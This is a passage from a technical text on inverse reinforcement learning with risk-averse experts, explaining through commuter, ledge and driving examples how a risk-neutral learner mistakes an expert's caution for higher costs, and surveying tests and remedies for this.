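A risk-neutral learner has a similar problem with a cautious expert, because an expert with a coherent risk measure acts as if the transitions were worse than they are. Suppose a second commuter minimizes CVaR at α = 0.5 and so treats the 20% chance of a late train as 40%. This commuter evaluates the train's cost as 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 and usually cycles. A learner given the true 20% and the cost of a punctual trip solves 0.8 × 5 + 0.2b = 9 and infers that a late trip costs 25 instead of 15. A learner watching the risk-neutral commuter makes the same mistake if its model puts the chance of a late train at only 10%, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1b = 7 also gives 25.

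The comparison is imperfect because the cautious commuter has no fixed second transition function. As with the wasps' nest on the hill, the expert gives extra weight to whichever outcome leads to higher costs, and that can depend on what the expert plans to do next. The distortion therefore changes with the policy, and no single correction to the learner's transitions would fix it. The theorems about wrong transitions don't strictly cover this expert because they assume a fixed alternative.

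Two other results do apply, since they cover every kind of expert that a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate leave risk aversion to future work, but their results apply to it directly. In their Theorem 56, the learner assumes Boltzmann-rational noise and the expert takes every action at least occasionally. The learner is certain to recover the right optimal policies in the training environment, whatever the true reward, if and only if the expert's most frequent actions are always the risk-neutral best ones. The cautious commuter usually cycles when the train has the lower average cost, so the guarantee fails. By Theorem 57, recovering the full ranking of policies requires that the expert differ from the learner's model only in the amount of noise.

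Misread caution and ordinary ambiguity differ most clearly in whether the true reward is among those that explain the training behavior. If the expert is risk-neutral, it is, and the learner has only failed to pick it. If the expert is cautious, it generally isn't, so a better rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can't recover it.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Changing the environment can remove the ordinary ambiguity. If a learner also watches the risk-neutral commuter on a line where half the trains run late, it gets a second equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 10. The two equations have only one solution, a = 5 and b = 15.

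The same idea works for longer tasks. Observing one environment leaves one cost per state undetermined. A second environment can double the number of equations, which is enough to determine every cost up to a shared constant when there are at least two actions. The constant doesn't matter if every run lasts equally long. The environments must differ enough for the equations to be independent, a condition that the results of Cao and colleagues and others also rely on.

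*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin and colleagues, describes a geometric version by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. In each environment, some directions of change in the reward are undetectable, and the angles between these directions in two environments measure how different the environments are. The first angle is uninformative because adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both. If the second angle is large enough, demonstrations from the two environments identify a reward that transfers anywhere. A reward learned in one environment transfers well to the other if the largest angle is small.

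All of this assumes a risk-neutral expert. The next table shows what a learner infers from pairs of train lines when it watches each commuter:

| Chances of a late train on the two lines | Inferred from the risk-neutral commuter (a, b) | Inferred from the cautious commuter (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5, 15 | 5, 15 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 5, 15 | 5, 25 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 5, 15 | 6, 21 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 5, 15 | 15, 15 |

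Each pair gives a unique answer, so data from only two lines wouldn't reveal an error. In the last row, the estimate implies that the cautious commuter doesn't mind being late at all. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 15 on both lines, because late trains fill the worst half of trips on each. A third line exposes the problem, so checking whether estimates agree across environments can serve as a test for caution.

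The first row is correct for both commuters because those two lines involve no uncertainty. An expert who assesses risk step by step adds no extra cost for risk when the next state is certain. Demonstrations from several deterministic environments could therefore reveal the true costs of even a very cautious expert. But they would not show how the expert treats risk, so a risk-neutral planner that used those costs on an uncertain line would be less careful than the expert.

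### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments the learner requests them in. Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses one environment from a fixed list in each round, where the expert then gives one or more demonstrations. The expert is noisily rational, with a known amount of noise, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. The aim is to learn a reward whose best policy does well in every environment on the list.

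Their algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the environments in turn until it has some information about every part of the reward that the list can reveal.
2. In the active phase, it estimates how strongly the best behavior in each environment would respond to changes in the reward. It then asks for a demonstration where this response is strongest in directions about which it has learned least, and updates its estimate.

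After n rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error in the inferred reward shrinks only at about 1/√n, but small errors cause a loss proportional to their square. The number of environments affects how long the warm-up lasts but not the rate afterwards. For environments outside the list, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce that term.

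Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. In a task with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100, which is the source of the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer. The full two-phase version caught up after about 60. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert with nothing to gain wanders at random, which shows the reachable squares are all equally good.

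Another experiment shows how much ordinary ambiguity can increase loss. The learner chose among 10 random environments that differed to varying degrees, and Villin and colleagues then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, it was 0.126 for the version without a warm-up, 0.136 for the two-phase version and 0.196 for cycling. A reward learned in a single environment gave 0.244, while copying the expert's actions from a single environment gave 0.200. The single-environment reward therefore transferred worse than copied behavior, although better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward and the simulated expert fitted the learner's model exactly. Choosing among the training environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same information.

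These 10 training environments were deterministic. An expert who was cautious about which state came next would have behaved in them like a risk-neutral expert, so the experiment can't show how the method handles caution.

### Whether a cautious expert meets the conditions

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who don't quite fit the model, provided that one reward, close to the true one, explains the expert in every environment. The two rewards may differ by at most 1/R, where R is the product of the noise parameter, the maximum size of the features and H(H + 1) for a task of H steps. With the values from the experiments, R is 20 × 1 × 100 × 101 = 202,000, so the limit is about five millionths when the largest permitted reward has length 1. Even if the expert differs from the model only in the amount of noise, the learner's estimate of that noise would have to be right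 to within about 0.0005% for a reward of full length. Hardly any real expert would qualify, cautious or not. The bounds seem much stricter than necessary, since the algorithm performed well without the warm-up that the theory requires, so a cautious expert's failure to meet this limit doesn't prove much.

The need for one reward across all environments is the more serious obstacle, because a cautious expert's surcharge usually changes from one environment to the next. A single reward can still work if the environments are all deterministic, so that there is no surcharge, or if they differ only in ways that leave each hazard and everything that follows it unchanged. It can also work if the expert uses CVaR and faces one hazard whose probability never exceeds α, but the reward that fits is then far from the true one, as it was for the walker on the ledge.

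When no single reward fits, the algorithm returns a compromise. On lines where 20%, 50% and 60% of trains run late, the cautious commuter values the train at 9, 15 and 15. The best least-squares fit has a punctual trip costing 6 and a late one about 22, and it is off by less than 1 on each line. An engineer could easily mistake errors that small for noise. The rule for choosing environments wouldn't reveal the conflict either, because it looks for directions in which the learner lacks information, not environments where the model fits badly. More demonstrations would make the learner more certain of the compromise.

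Even where the extended guarantee holds, it measures success by average cost. By that standard, the cautious commuter loses 0.5 on every bicycle trip, and the guarantee counts this loss as the expert's error. A learned policy could meet the bound by taking the train, which the commuter chose to avoid.

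## Checking whether a learned reward has absorbed caution

To show that a learner misread caution as cost, an engineer needs evidence that a risk-neutral expert with fixed costs could not have produced. A high learned cost on a hazard isn't enough, because some experts really do dislike the hazard that much. A good fit to the demonstrations doesn't rule out a misreading. Four tests can provide this evidence, but each can miss caution in some circumstances.

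### Fitting the reward at two hazard levels

The most direct test uses demonstrations from the same expert at two levels of hazard or noise. The engineer fits a risk-neutral reward to each set and compares the learned costs. These should agree to within sampling error if the expert minimizes average cost, but will usually differ by more than that if the expert is cautious.

The fits can also disagree because several rewards explain the same behavior and the learner picked a different one each time. The simplest precaution is to fix every cost except one and compare only that one. The choice of the free cost matters a great deal. For the walker who applies CVaR at α = 0.1, a risk-neutral learner infers these costs:

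| Chance of a fall | Step cost, if the fall is fixed at 100 | Fall cost, if the step is fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.08 | 74 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 72 | 333 |

Running the test twice, once with the fall cost free and once with the step cost free, exposes the caution with either pair of hazards. Running it only one way can miss it. With the fall cost free, hazards of 2% and 8% give estimates that agree perfectly, but both are ten times the true cost. With the step cost free, hazards of 8% and 30% give estimates of 74 and 72, a gap small enough to blame on noise.

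The test needs far fewer demonstrations if the engineer can adjust the cost of the detour. When the detour costs 10, the noisy walker hardly ever takes the 2% ledge, and 4,000 crossings give the ledge's value only to within about 0.6. When the detour costs 22, the walker takes each path half the time, and about 40 crossings give the same precision. An even split also shows that the two paths have equal value however noisy the walker's choices are, so a wrong guess about the noise doesn't affect that conclusion.

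When many costs are free parameters, comparing them one by one is unreliable. The engineer can instead fit one reward to both sets of demonstrations and check whether separate rewards fit better by more than chance would explain. Nagengast and colleagues did something similar with the people who steered a virtual ball. They fitted each person's corrections first with a separate slope for each noise level and then with a shared slope, and compared the errors using an F-test. Most people's slopes differed between noise levels, which counts as a positive result if their private costs stayed the same when the noise changed. Nagengast and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because only the statistics of the task changed.

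### Comparing choices with and without uncertainty

A second test fits costs twice, once to all the data and once only to the situations where the expert knew what would happen, and compares the results. It relies on Lazzati and Metelli's result that risk attitudes make no difference in a deterministic environment. Their expert maximizes the expected value of an increasing function of total reward. If each plan leads to one certain total, the plan with the highest total also has the highest value, whatever the shape of the function. If the fit to all the data puts a higher cost on the hazard, the difference is an estimate of how much caution added to the learned cost.

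The engineer needs stretches of behavior that are free of uncertainty but still involve the cost in question. These can be hard to find, since nobody takes an action they know will end in a fall. The driving game that Majumdar and colleagues used in 2017 shows one way to get them. A lead car changed its speed or direction at random every two seconds, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next change. For a while after each change, the following driver knew exactly what the lead car would do. Majumdar and colleagues inferred the driver's costs from the 1.7 seconds after each change, and estimated the risk measure from a longer stretch that included the 0.3 seconds before the change. Fitting a second set of costs to all the data and comparing it with the first would test whether the learned costs had absorbed caution.

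Such stretches are free of caution only if the driver isn't already preparing for the next change. A driver who starts to pull back half a second early contaminates the supposedly certain data. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that without the countdown, cautious drivers might keep a large, constant distance instead of pulling back before each change. Every phase of the driving would then reflect caution.

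The result by Lazzati and Metelli also assumes an expert who never errs. Suppose a noisy expert values x euros at √x. To this expert, €100 and €81 differ in value by 1, while €19 and nothing differ by 4.4, though the difference is €19 in both cases. The expert makes more mistakes in the first choice, so a risk-neutral learner would conclude that the first €19 are worth more than the last €19 of the €100. This kind of expert distorts even the costs fitted under certainty. An expert with a coherent risk measure doesn't cause this problem, because such a measure leaves certain costs unchanged.

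There is some evidence that people's caution fades as uncertainty disappears. In *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, people combined uncertain visual feedback with what they had learned about a task. When their responses carried a cost, they shifted them more as the feedback became more uncertain, and not at all when it was unambiguous. A simple wish to save effort would not have produced that pattern.

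### Looking just before possible accidents

If a learner has only a few features, it may be unable to represent the surcharge, and the caution then shows up as prediction errors. These errors should be concentrated where the surcharge is largest, which is where a small change of luck would greatly change later costs. This third test requires only demonstrations held back from training and a record of when an accident was possible. A positive result is a consistent error in one direction, such as predicted following distances that are too short just before the lead car might brake.

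In the 2017 game, one very cautious driver dropped back shortly before each change and closed the gap again once the lead car had acted. The risk-neutral model didn't predict that the driver would drop back, and it badly underestimated the distance.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar moment in their 2018 game, when the cars were less than four car lengths apart and the lead car might have braked. Their risk-sensitive model predicted that the driver would brake with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely, and many of them had the driver moving closer. For the same driver, the risk-sensitive model did noticeably worse than the risk-neutral model in four of the 51 test segments, all at distances of roughly five to six car lengths, where a collision was unlikely. These results fit the expected pattern, but they come from a few moments that the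 researchers examined because they stood out. Averaging the signed errors at each distance would give better evidence.

This test detects caution that the costs have not absorbed, so a clean result is reassuring only if the learner had little freedom to adjust its costs. Errors near accidents can also have ordinary causes. Dangerous moments are rare, so the learner has little data about them, and the expert may respond to something the recording leaves out, such as brake lights. An engineer can check for these causes by measuring the errors around equally rare and abrupt events that carry no danger. If those errors are just as large, caution is probably not the cause.

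### Predicting behavior in a changed environment

The fourth test measures whether the reward works in a different environment, which is what the engineer cares about. It needs at least a few demonstrations from an environment with different hazards. Changing the environment may cost less than collecting the demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions and a robotics laboratory that can alter the mass or friction of objects, and notes that a skilled operator's time costs much more than such changes.

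A failed prediction is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates errors in the reward from errors in the model of the new environment's transitions, and either kind can spoil a prediction. Three fits help to tell the causes apart:

1. Predict behavior in the new environment with the reward learned in training.
2. Fit a new risk-neutral reward to half of the new demonstrations and predict the other half.
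3. Fit a single risk-neutral reward to both environments and predict held-back behavior in each.

If the locally fitted reward also fails, the features or the transition model may be inadequate, and the test gives no clear information about transfer. If the local and shared rewards both succeed, the original reward failed because of ordinary ambiguity, since a reward that worked in both places existed and the learner chose another. If separate rewards succeed but a shared reward fails, the engineer has reason to suspect that the original reward absorbed caution, and can check whether its errors run in the direction expected for its type of surcharge. A shared reward can also succeed when the expert is cautious, as it does for the CVaR walker when the chance of a fall is 10% or less, but the misreading is then harmless in the environments tested.

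Average performance is a poor measure for this test. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) point out that when rewards are random, a learner that uses only expected returns can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean but very different tails. Similarly, an engineer who compares only average following distances can't tell a cautious driver from a bold one if both average four car lengths, even though only the bold one sometimes comes within one.

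### What else can produce a positive result

All four tests can give a positive result when the expert isn't cautious. One possible cause is that the expert has a wrong belief about the probabilities. Drivers in both games had to learn these by watching the lead car. In the 2017 game, the lead car had only a 2.5% chance of slowing down at each change. A practice minute contained 30 changes, so a driver had a 47% chance of finishing it without seeing the car slow down. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that their very cautious driver overestimated how sharply the car would slow. In the 2018 game, the lead car braked about 12 times a minute, so drivers were less likely to still have a badly wrong belief by the time of the test.

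Telling people the true odds is a good check, and Kwon and colleagues did this in their yellow-light experiment. In some questions they gave no probability, in others they said the light had a 5% chance of turning red, and in others they said it had turned red for 19 of 380 earlier cars. Most people chose to stop in every version, so ignorance of the odds can't be the whole explanation. They also stopped whether they had eight seconds to decide or as long as they liked, so haste is an unlikely cause.

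When nobody can tell the expert the odds, the engineer can change which outcome is worse while keeping the probabilities the same. If the driving game penalized falling behind more than getting close, a cautious driver would start preparing for the lead car to accelerate, while a driver who merely believed that the car brakes often would still expect it to brake.

The expert may also care about something that the reward has no feature for. A driver might stop at a yellow light because running a red one is illegal or dangerous, whatever the fine. Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment without this complication, in which people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable tower, and the ten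 who worked with the robot preferred it in 75% of trials. This suggests that caution alone can change choices, but the caution could be very slight. A risk-neutral learner could fit the preference by assigning just under 100 points, instead of 105, to an unstable tower that stands.

Habit is a third possible cause. The drivers on the moving platform, whose corrections barely changed with the width of the road, may have been following old routines. A walker who takes the detour out of habit will keep taking it when falls become rarer, so the inferred fall cost will rise, as it can for a cautious expert. If the walker's choices always imply a value of 22 for the ledge, the learner infers a fall cost of 1,000 at a 2% hazard and 10,000 at a 0.2% hazard. The best way to tell whether caution is the cause is to remove the hazard altogether. A walker who trusts a new guardrail has no reason to avoid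 the ledge out of caution, but may still avoid it out of habit or a dislike of heights. If the detours continue at first but stop after some practice, habit is the more likely of those two causes.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly judge a cheaper package and buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper values the packaging. In extreme cases, the robot mistakes the worst possible feedback for the best and learns the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, a walker who has never heard of the ledge path will seem very afraid of falling to a learner that assumes they knew about it.

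### What the driving weights show

The two driving studies come closest to showing a real learner misreading real caution. But in the 2018 study, the weight on being closer than 2.5 meters, the distance at which the cars almost touch, more than doubled for one cautious driver under the risk-neutral fit and halved for the most cautious driver.

The weights in each fit sum to one, so they can't show whether a cost rose in absolute terms. In the ledge example, if the only two costs are 2 for the step and 100 for the fall, the fall's share of the total is 0.980. After a risk-neutral learner raises the fall cost to 1,000, its share is 0.998. This tenfold increase barely changes the fall's share, but it cuts the step's share to about a tenth of what it was, even though the step's cost is unchanged.

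Making the weights sum to one doesn't change the ratios between them. For the driver whose closeness weight rose, that weight also rose relative to the weights on the other three features that govern following distance, by a factor of 6.9 for hanging back, 2.3 for jerky acceleration and 1.5 for differences in speed. For the most cautious driver, it fell by about half relative to all three. The scaling therefore doesn't explain why the weight rose for one driver and fell for the other.

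The size of a weight also depends on how the researchers scaled its feature. In both fits for the most cautious driver, the weight on hanging back is more than five times the weight on closeness, which seems to suggest that this driver hated falling behind. But the formula for the closeness feature gives 0.62 at one meter nearer than 2.5 meters, and the formula for hanging back gives only 0.025 at one meter farther away. Multiplying by the weights gives the cost of a meter too close, relative to a meter too far back:

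| Driver | Risk-sensitive fit | Risk-neutral fit |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious driver | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Second cautious driver | 2.9 | 20 |

The second driver's higher closeness weight looks like caution absorbed into the cost function, but someone who feared a collision would also give extra weight to the chance of the lead car braking. The risk-sensitive model assigned a very low probability to the lead car braking, and explained the driver's own early braking by uncertainty about the lead car's acceleration. The higher closeness weight may therefore reflect a mistaken belief, or a fit that divides the explanation arbitrarily between costs and probabilities.

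### How much better the risk-sensitive models predicted

Predictions provide clearer evidence than the weights. On about a minute of separate driving, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten participants, by an average of 10.6%. The improvement was 22.0% and 13.3% for the two cautious drivers, and 2.6% for a third who seemed risk-neutral. Singh and colleagues describe the most cautious driver's weights in the two fits as extremely similar, so they credit that driver's improvement to the risk measure. This is the main support for their claim that adjusting costs is not enough.

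Some of the improvement may come from the risk-sensitive model's eight extra parameters, which describe the risk envelope, rather than from caution. For the apparently risk-neutral driver, the model also reduced the error in sideways position by 12.0% and in sideways speed by 13.7%, although Singh and colleagues say the risk came mainly from the lead car's acceleration and braking. The sideways errors were small to begin with, but the gain was several times larger in the direction with less risk, which suggests that flexibility alone helps.

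The 2017 study avoids one problem with this comparison, because its costs came from behavior after the lead car had acted. Its risk-neutral model solved the same planning problem with an average in place of the risk measure, so its costs apparently could not have absorbed caution. The risk-sensitive model predicted distance better for eight of the ten participants, though for two of them the improvement was only 0.1 on an error of about 3 to 4. For one participant it did far worse, with an error of 11.6 against 5.6. The fitted envelope for that person covered almost every possible distribution, so the model predicted extreme caution, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it needed more data. This failure nearly canceled the gains in the average error over all ten people, which was 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one. Without that participant, the risk-sensitive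 model's average error was 13% lower.

Both studies kept the probabilities of the lead car's actions the same in training and testing. They show that a model with a risk measure can predict cautious people better in familiar conditions, but they don't test whether it still does when those probabilities change. A risk-neutral model that predicted equally well in these tests could still predict poorly once the lead car began to brake more or less often.

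### Experiments with a wrong model of the expert

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how far a learned reward ends up from the truth when the learner misunderstands the expert. They simulated experts with known rewards and a range of biases, including pessimism, which increases the probability of each outcome according to how bad it is and then takes the average. This uses the same distorted probabilities as the pessimistic reading of entropic risk, but leaves out the penalty for moving away from the true ones. At a strength of 0.02, this pessimist puts the cost of the ledge at 15.1, compared with 8.0 for the entropic walker, and so takes the detour.

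In their main tests, Chan and colleagues used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward after observing the expert. When the learner treated a biased expert as noisily rational, it often scored worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. The ledge example shows how this happens. Suppose a learner gives equal probability to penalties of 100, 400 and 1,000 for a fall, and the true penalty is 100. It observes the cautious walker taking the detour and models the walker as noisily rational with σ = 2. After one detour, its probability for the true penalty drops from 33% to 3%, and after three it is about 1 in 10,000.

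More encouragingly, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. With a correct model, some biased experts even revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones. A walker's caution can help in the same way. A risk-neutral walker takes the ledge whether the penalty for a fall is 20 or 100, so its choice doesn't reveal which is correct. The cautious walker takes the ledge if the penalty is 20 and the detour if it is 100.

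Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about small mistakes. They prove that a tiny error in the model of the expert can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on an expert constructed to deviate at exactly the observed actions. They also show that if the likelihood curves in every direction of the reward in every state, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average difference between the expert's behavior and the model's. This condition fails if some cost has no effect on the choice in some state, and the closeness feature has almost no effect for a driver six car lengths back. The model's error about the cautious walker is also large. With the true costs, a noisily rational model gives the ledge a probability of 95%, but the walker takes it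 0.25% of the time.

In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the learned reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the expert's behavior. Some simulated experts underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid with traps, which is the reverse of caution. They also collected demonstrations from ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, and a better model of their behavior led to a more accurate reward. These mistakes came from a lack of skill, so they are only indirect evidence about caution.

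Hong and colleagues deliberately measured the error in the reward and not its performance elsewhere. They explain that some environments can turn a small disagreement between two rewards into a large loss, so no general bound on performance is possible without knowing the new environment. A small reward error is therefore not a promise of good transfer. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Expert | Learned a reward? | Tested that reward in a changed environment? |
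|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | People driving | Yes | No |
| Singh and colleagues | People driving | Yes | No |
| Nagengast and colleagues | People steering a ball | No, the points were known | No, but the noise changed |
| Kwon and colleagues | People choosing between payoffs | No, the payoffs were known | No, but the odds changed |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated, with biases including pessimism | Yes | No |
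| Hong and colleagues | Simulated, and people landing a spacecraft | Yes | No |
| *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Simulated and noisily rational | Yes | Yes |

None of these seven studies combines a cautious expert, a learned reward and a changed environment. A small extension to the driving game would combine all three. After the usual training, the experimenters could lower the lead car's chance of braking from 30% to 5%, tell the drivers, and record a few more minutes of driving. If the extra weight on closeness in a driver's learned reward really is caution misread as an extra penalty on the outcome, the risk-neutral reward should now predict following distances that are too short.

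## Choosing and applying a remedy

An engineer who finds that a learned reward represents the expert's caution as an extra penalty doesn't always have to fix it. If the machine will operate under the same hazards, noise and dynamics as the expert did, the penalty does no harm, because it reproduces the expert's choices.

If the chance of an accident will change a little, the engineer can check whether the change matters by fitting the costs twice, once with the surcharge assigned to the outcome and once with it assigned to the approach. For a single hazard that was rare in training and stays fairly rare, the two rewards err in opposite directions, so the expert's value lies between theirs or equals one of them. When both rewards favor the same action, the expert would choose it too. With an 8% chance of a fall, for example, the ledge costs 82 under one reward and 28 under the other. If the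 alternative costs 25, both rewards favor avoiding the ledge, and the expert would avoid it too. If the alternative costs 50, the rewards favor different actions, and the engineer needs a better model of the expert.

### When new prices are enough

A risk-neutral learner can copy one kind of cautious expert exactly, at least in one-off choices. This expert ranks plans by the average of some function of the total cost z, as expected-utility theory assumes. Take the function exp(0.05z) − 1, which grows faster than z. Minimizing its average leads to the same choices as minimizing entropic risk with θ = 0.05. A learner that may give every outcome a new price can simply use the values of this function:

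| Outcome | True total cost | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 2 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 10 | 0.65 |
| Crossing with a fall | 102 | 163 |

With a 2% chance of a fall, the average penalty for taking the ledge is 3.36, so the learner takes the detour. With a 0.2% chance, it is 0.43, so the learner crosses. The entropic walker makes the same choices, and the penalties stay correct at every other probability. The learner in the earlier example failed with this walker because it could change only the penalty for a fall, when the detour and the safe crossing needed new penalties too.

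The new costs reproduce the expert's best choice but not how often a noisy expert errs. At 2%, the gap between the two paths is about 7 times smaller under the new costs than under the walker's risk-adjusted costs, and at 0.2% it is 13 times smaller, so no single noise level fits both. No such costs exist for the walker who uses CVaR at α = 0.1, who treats a 10% chance of a fall as being as bad as a certain fall. An average of fixed costs can do that only if a fall costs no more than a safe crossing.

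The method also fails when costs add up over time. Two detours in a row have a true cost of 20, which the function transforms to 1.72. A learner that adds the transformed cost of each detour gets 0.65 twice, or 1.30. If the alternative is a single path with a certain cost of 18, which transforms to 1.46, the walker takes that path but the learner takes the two detours. The transformation causes this mistake, since neither option involves uncertainty and a risk-neutral learner with the true costs would choose the single path.

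### Whether to copy the caution

Before choosing a method, the engineer has to decide what the machine should learn from the expert. It could learn only the task and do it at the lowest average cost, or it could also learn the expert's caution.

A delivery company has good reason to leave the walker's caution out of its robots. Suppose the robots cross the 2% ledge 10,000 times a day and fall independently of each other. Crossing costs about 40,000 a day in total, against 100,000 for the detour, and the total varies so little that the worst tenth of days averages only about 42,500. A company exactly as cautious as the walker would therefore choose the ledge if it judged each day's total by CVaR. The expert's caution may also come from something the machine doesn't share, such as slow reactions or a wrong idea of the odds.

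A passenger's position is different, because one person can't average the harm from a crash over a fleet. If the walker would be riding on the robot, the caution is part of what the walker wants from it. Lazzati and Metelli similarly define a machine as imitating the expert well if its behavior scores highly by the expert's own utility function. A machine that only shares the road with a cautious driver also needs a model of the caution, whatever its own driving style, because it has to predict when the driver will brake.

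An engineer who wants the caution only under training conditions doesn't need to explain it. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* proposes copying the whole spread of the expert's total rewards, mainly for cases where the reward is already known. But that spread comes from the demonstrations, and the expert would produce a different one on a hill with different hazards.

Once the environment changes, a surcharge can lead to the wrong choice whether the robot is meant to minimize average cost or to copy the walker. Under either aim, the robot should use the ledge when it has a guardrail, but a surcharge on the approach makes the robot avoid it. The robot should also use the ledge when the chance of a fall is 30% and the alternative costs 150, but a surcharge on the outcome makes it choose the alternative.

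If an engineer notices too little caution elsewhere and adds a risk measure to the planner while keeping the learned costs, the planner counts the caution twice. With CVaR at α = 0.1 and a learned fall cost of 1,000, the 2% ledge has a risk-adjusted cost of 202, compared with 22 for the expert. If the surcharge is on the approach instead, the figure is 40. The planner should use a risk measure only with costs that contain no caution, and the remaining methods are meant to find or protect such costs.

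### When the engineer knows the costs

Costs sometimes come from repair bills or from the rules of a game. They can then stay fixed, and the learner has to put all of the caution into the risk envelope. Majumdar and colleagues do this for any coherent risk measure with linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints:

1. Start with an envelope that contains every possible distribution over the outcomes.
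2. For each demonstration, consider the distributions under which the expert's action would have had the lowest average cost. Among these, find the highest average cost that the action can have.
3. Remove every distribution that would give the action a higher average cost than that.

Suppose the walker can choose how far to keep from the edge of a path. Keeping d meters away costs d² in effort. A gust has a 2% chance and does damage of 100 − 20d. If the walker acts as if the chance of a gust were q, the average cost is

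d² + q(100 − 20d),

which is lowest at d = 10q. A risk-neutral walker stays 0.2 meters from the edge. The cautious walker treats the chance as 20% and stays 2 meters away. A learner that knows the costs sees the 2 meters, works out that only q = 20% explains them, and removes every distribution in which a gust is more likely than that. The price of damage never moves. To find the lowest chance of a gust in the envelope, the learner would have to watch the walker somewhere that a gust helps.

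Singh and colleagues prove that, given unlimited error-free demonstrations from closely spaced states, the fitted envelope eventually predicts every action correctly, though it may still differ from the true envelope. They assume that the cost of each outcome curves strictly upwards as the action changes, as it does with d². In their simulation with ten state variables, the prediction error fell sharply within the first 10 demonstrations. Without the curvature assumption, the fitted envelope still contains the true one, so the method tends to overstate the expert's caution. It also tends to do so when data are scarce, as with the driver whose envelope covered almost every distribution.

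Wrong costs reverse the usual misreading. If the engineer enters half the true damage, the learner can explain the 2 meters only with a 40% chance of a gust, so it mistakes cost for caution.

A single slip by the demonstrator can also cause a lasting error, because the method never restores a distribution it has removed. If the walker strays to 0.2 meters from the edge once, the learner permanently rules out every chance above 2%. Majumdar and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a cautious driver becomes risk-neutral halfway through the demonstrations. The method still classifies the driver as cautious, because it has already discarded the distributions that would describe the new behavior.

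### When part of the behavior involves no uncertainty

If nobody knows the costs, the engineer may still be able to infer them from moments when the expert knew what would happen, since caution doesn't affect those choices. Majumdar and colleagues did this in the driving game with a countdown. Inferring the risk envelope took one more step, because a driver preparing for the lead car's next move has a plan for every move it might make, and the recording shows only the plan for the move it made. They calculated the missing reactions from the fitted costs and then ran the linear program on the preparations.

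The method assumes that the driver looks only one move ahead. Singh and colleagues explain that when the driver looks several moves ahead, the driver's unobserved plans depend on further unobserved plans, and the linear program becomes a problem too hard to solve.

Another weakness is that the costs can be accurate only for situations that the expert enters. A very cautious driver seldom reacts at close range, so the recordings contain little information about how much the driver minds being close. Errors in the costs then lead to errors in the fitted probability. In the gust example, if the fitted cost of damage is half what it should be, the fitted probability doubles. Chen and colleagues, who use a similar two-stage method, also say that its performance depends heavily on how well it recovers the costs.

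### When costs and caution are both unknown

If the costs are unknown and the demonstrations have no stretches where outcomes are certain, the learner has to fit the costs and the expert's attitude to risk together. This is hard because the expert's behavior depends on probabilities multiplied by cost weights. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which makes the problem linear again. They scale the cost weights to sum to one, as the probabilities already do, so summing the products for an outcome gives its probability, and summing them for a cost feature gives its weight.

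Suppose that in the gust example the true weights on effort and damage are 0.5 each. The distance d then depends only on the product for damage in a gust, divided by the total weight on effort. All three rows below predict a distance of 2 meters:

| | Effort, no gust | Damage, no gust | Effort, gust | Damage, gust | Implied chance of a gust | Implied weight on damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
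| Cautious walker, true costs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Risk-neutral walker, raised damage cost | 0.089 | 0.891 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 2% | 0.91 |
| Not a product | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.50 |

The numbers in the last row cannot come from multiplying one set of probabilities by one set of weights. In such a product, each "gust" entry is the same multiple of the matching "no gust" entry, which means the grid has rank one. The linear program doesn't enforce this, because the constraint would make the problem nonlinear. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking afterwards whether the solutions at the corners of the fitted set are close to rank one.

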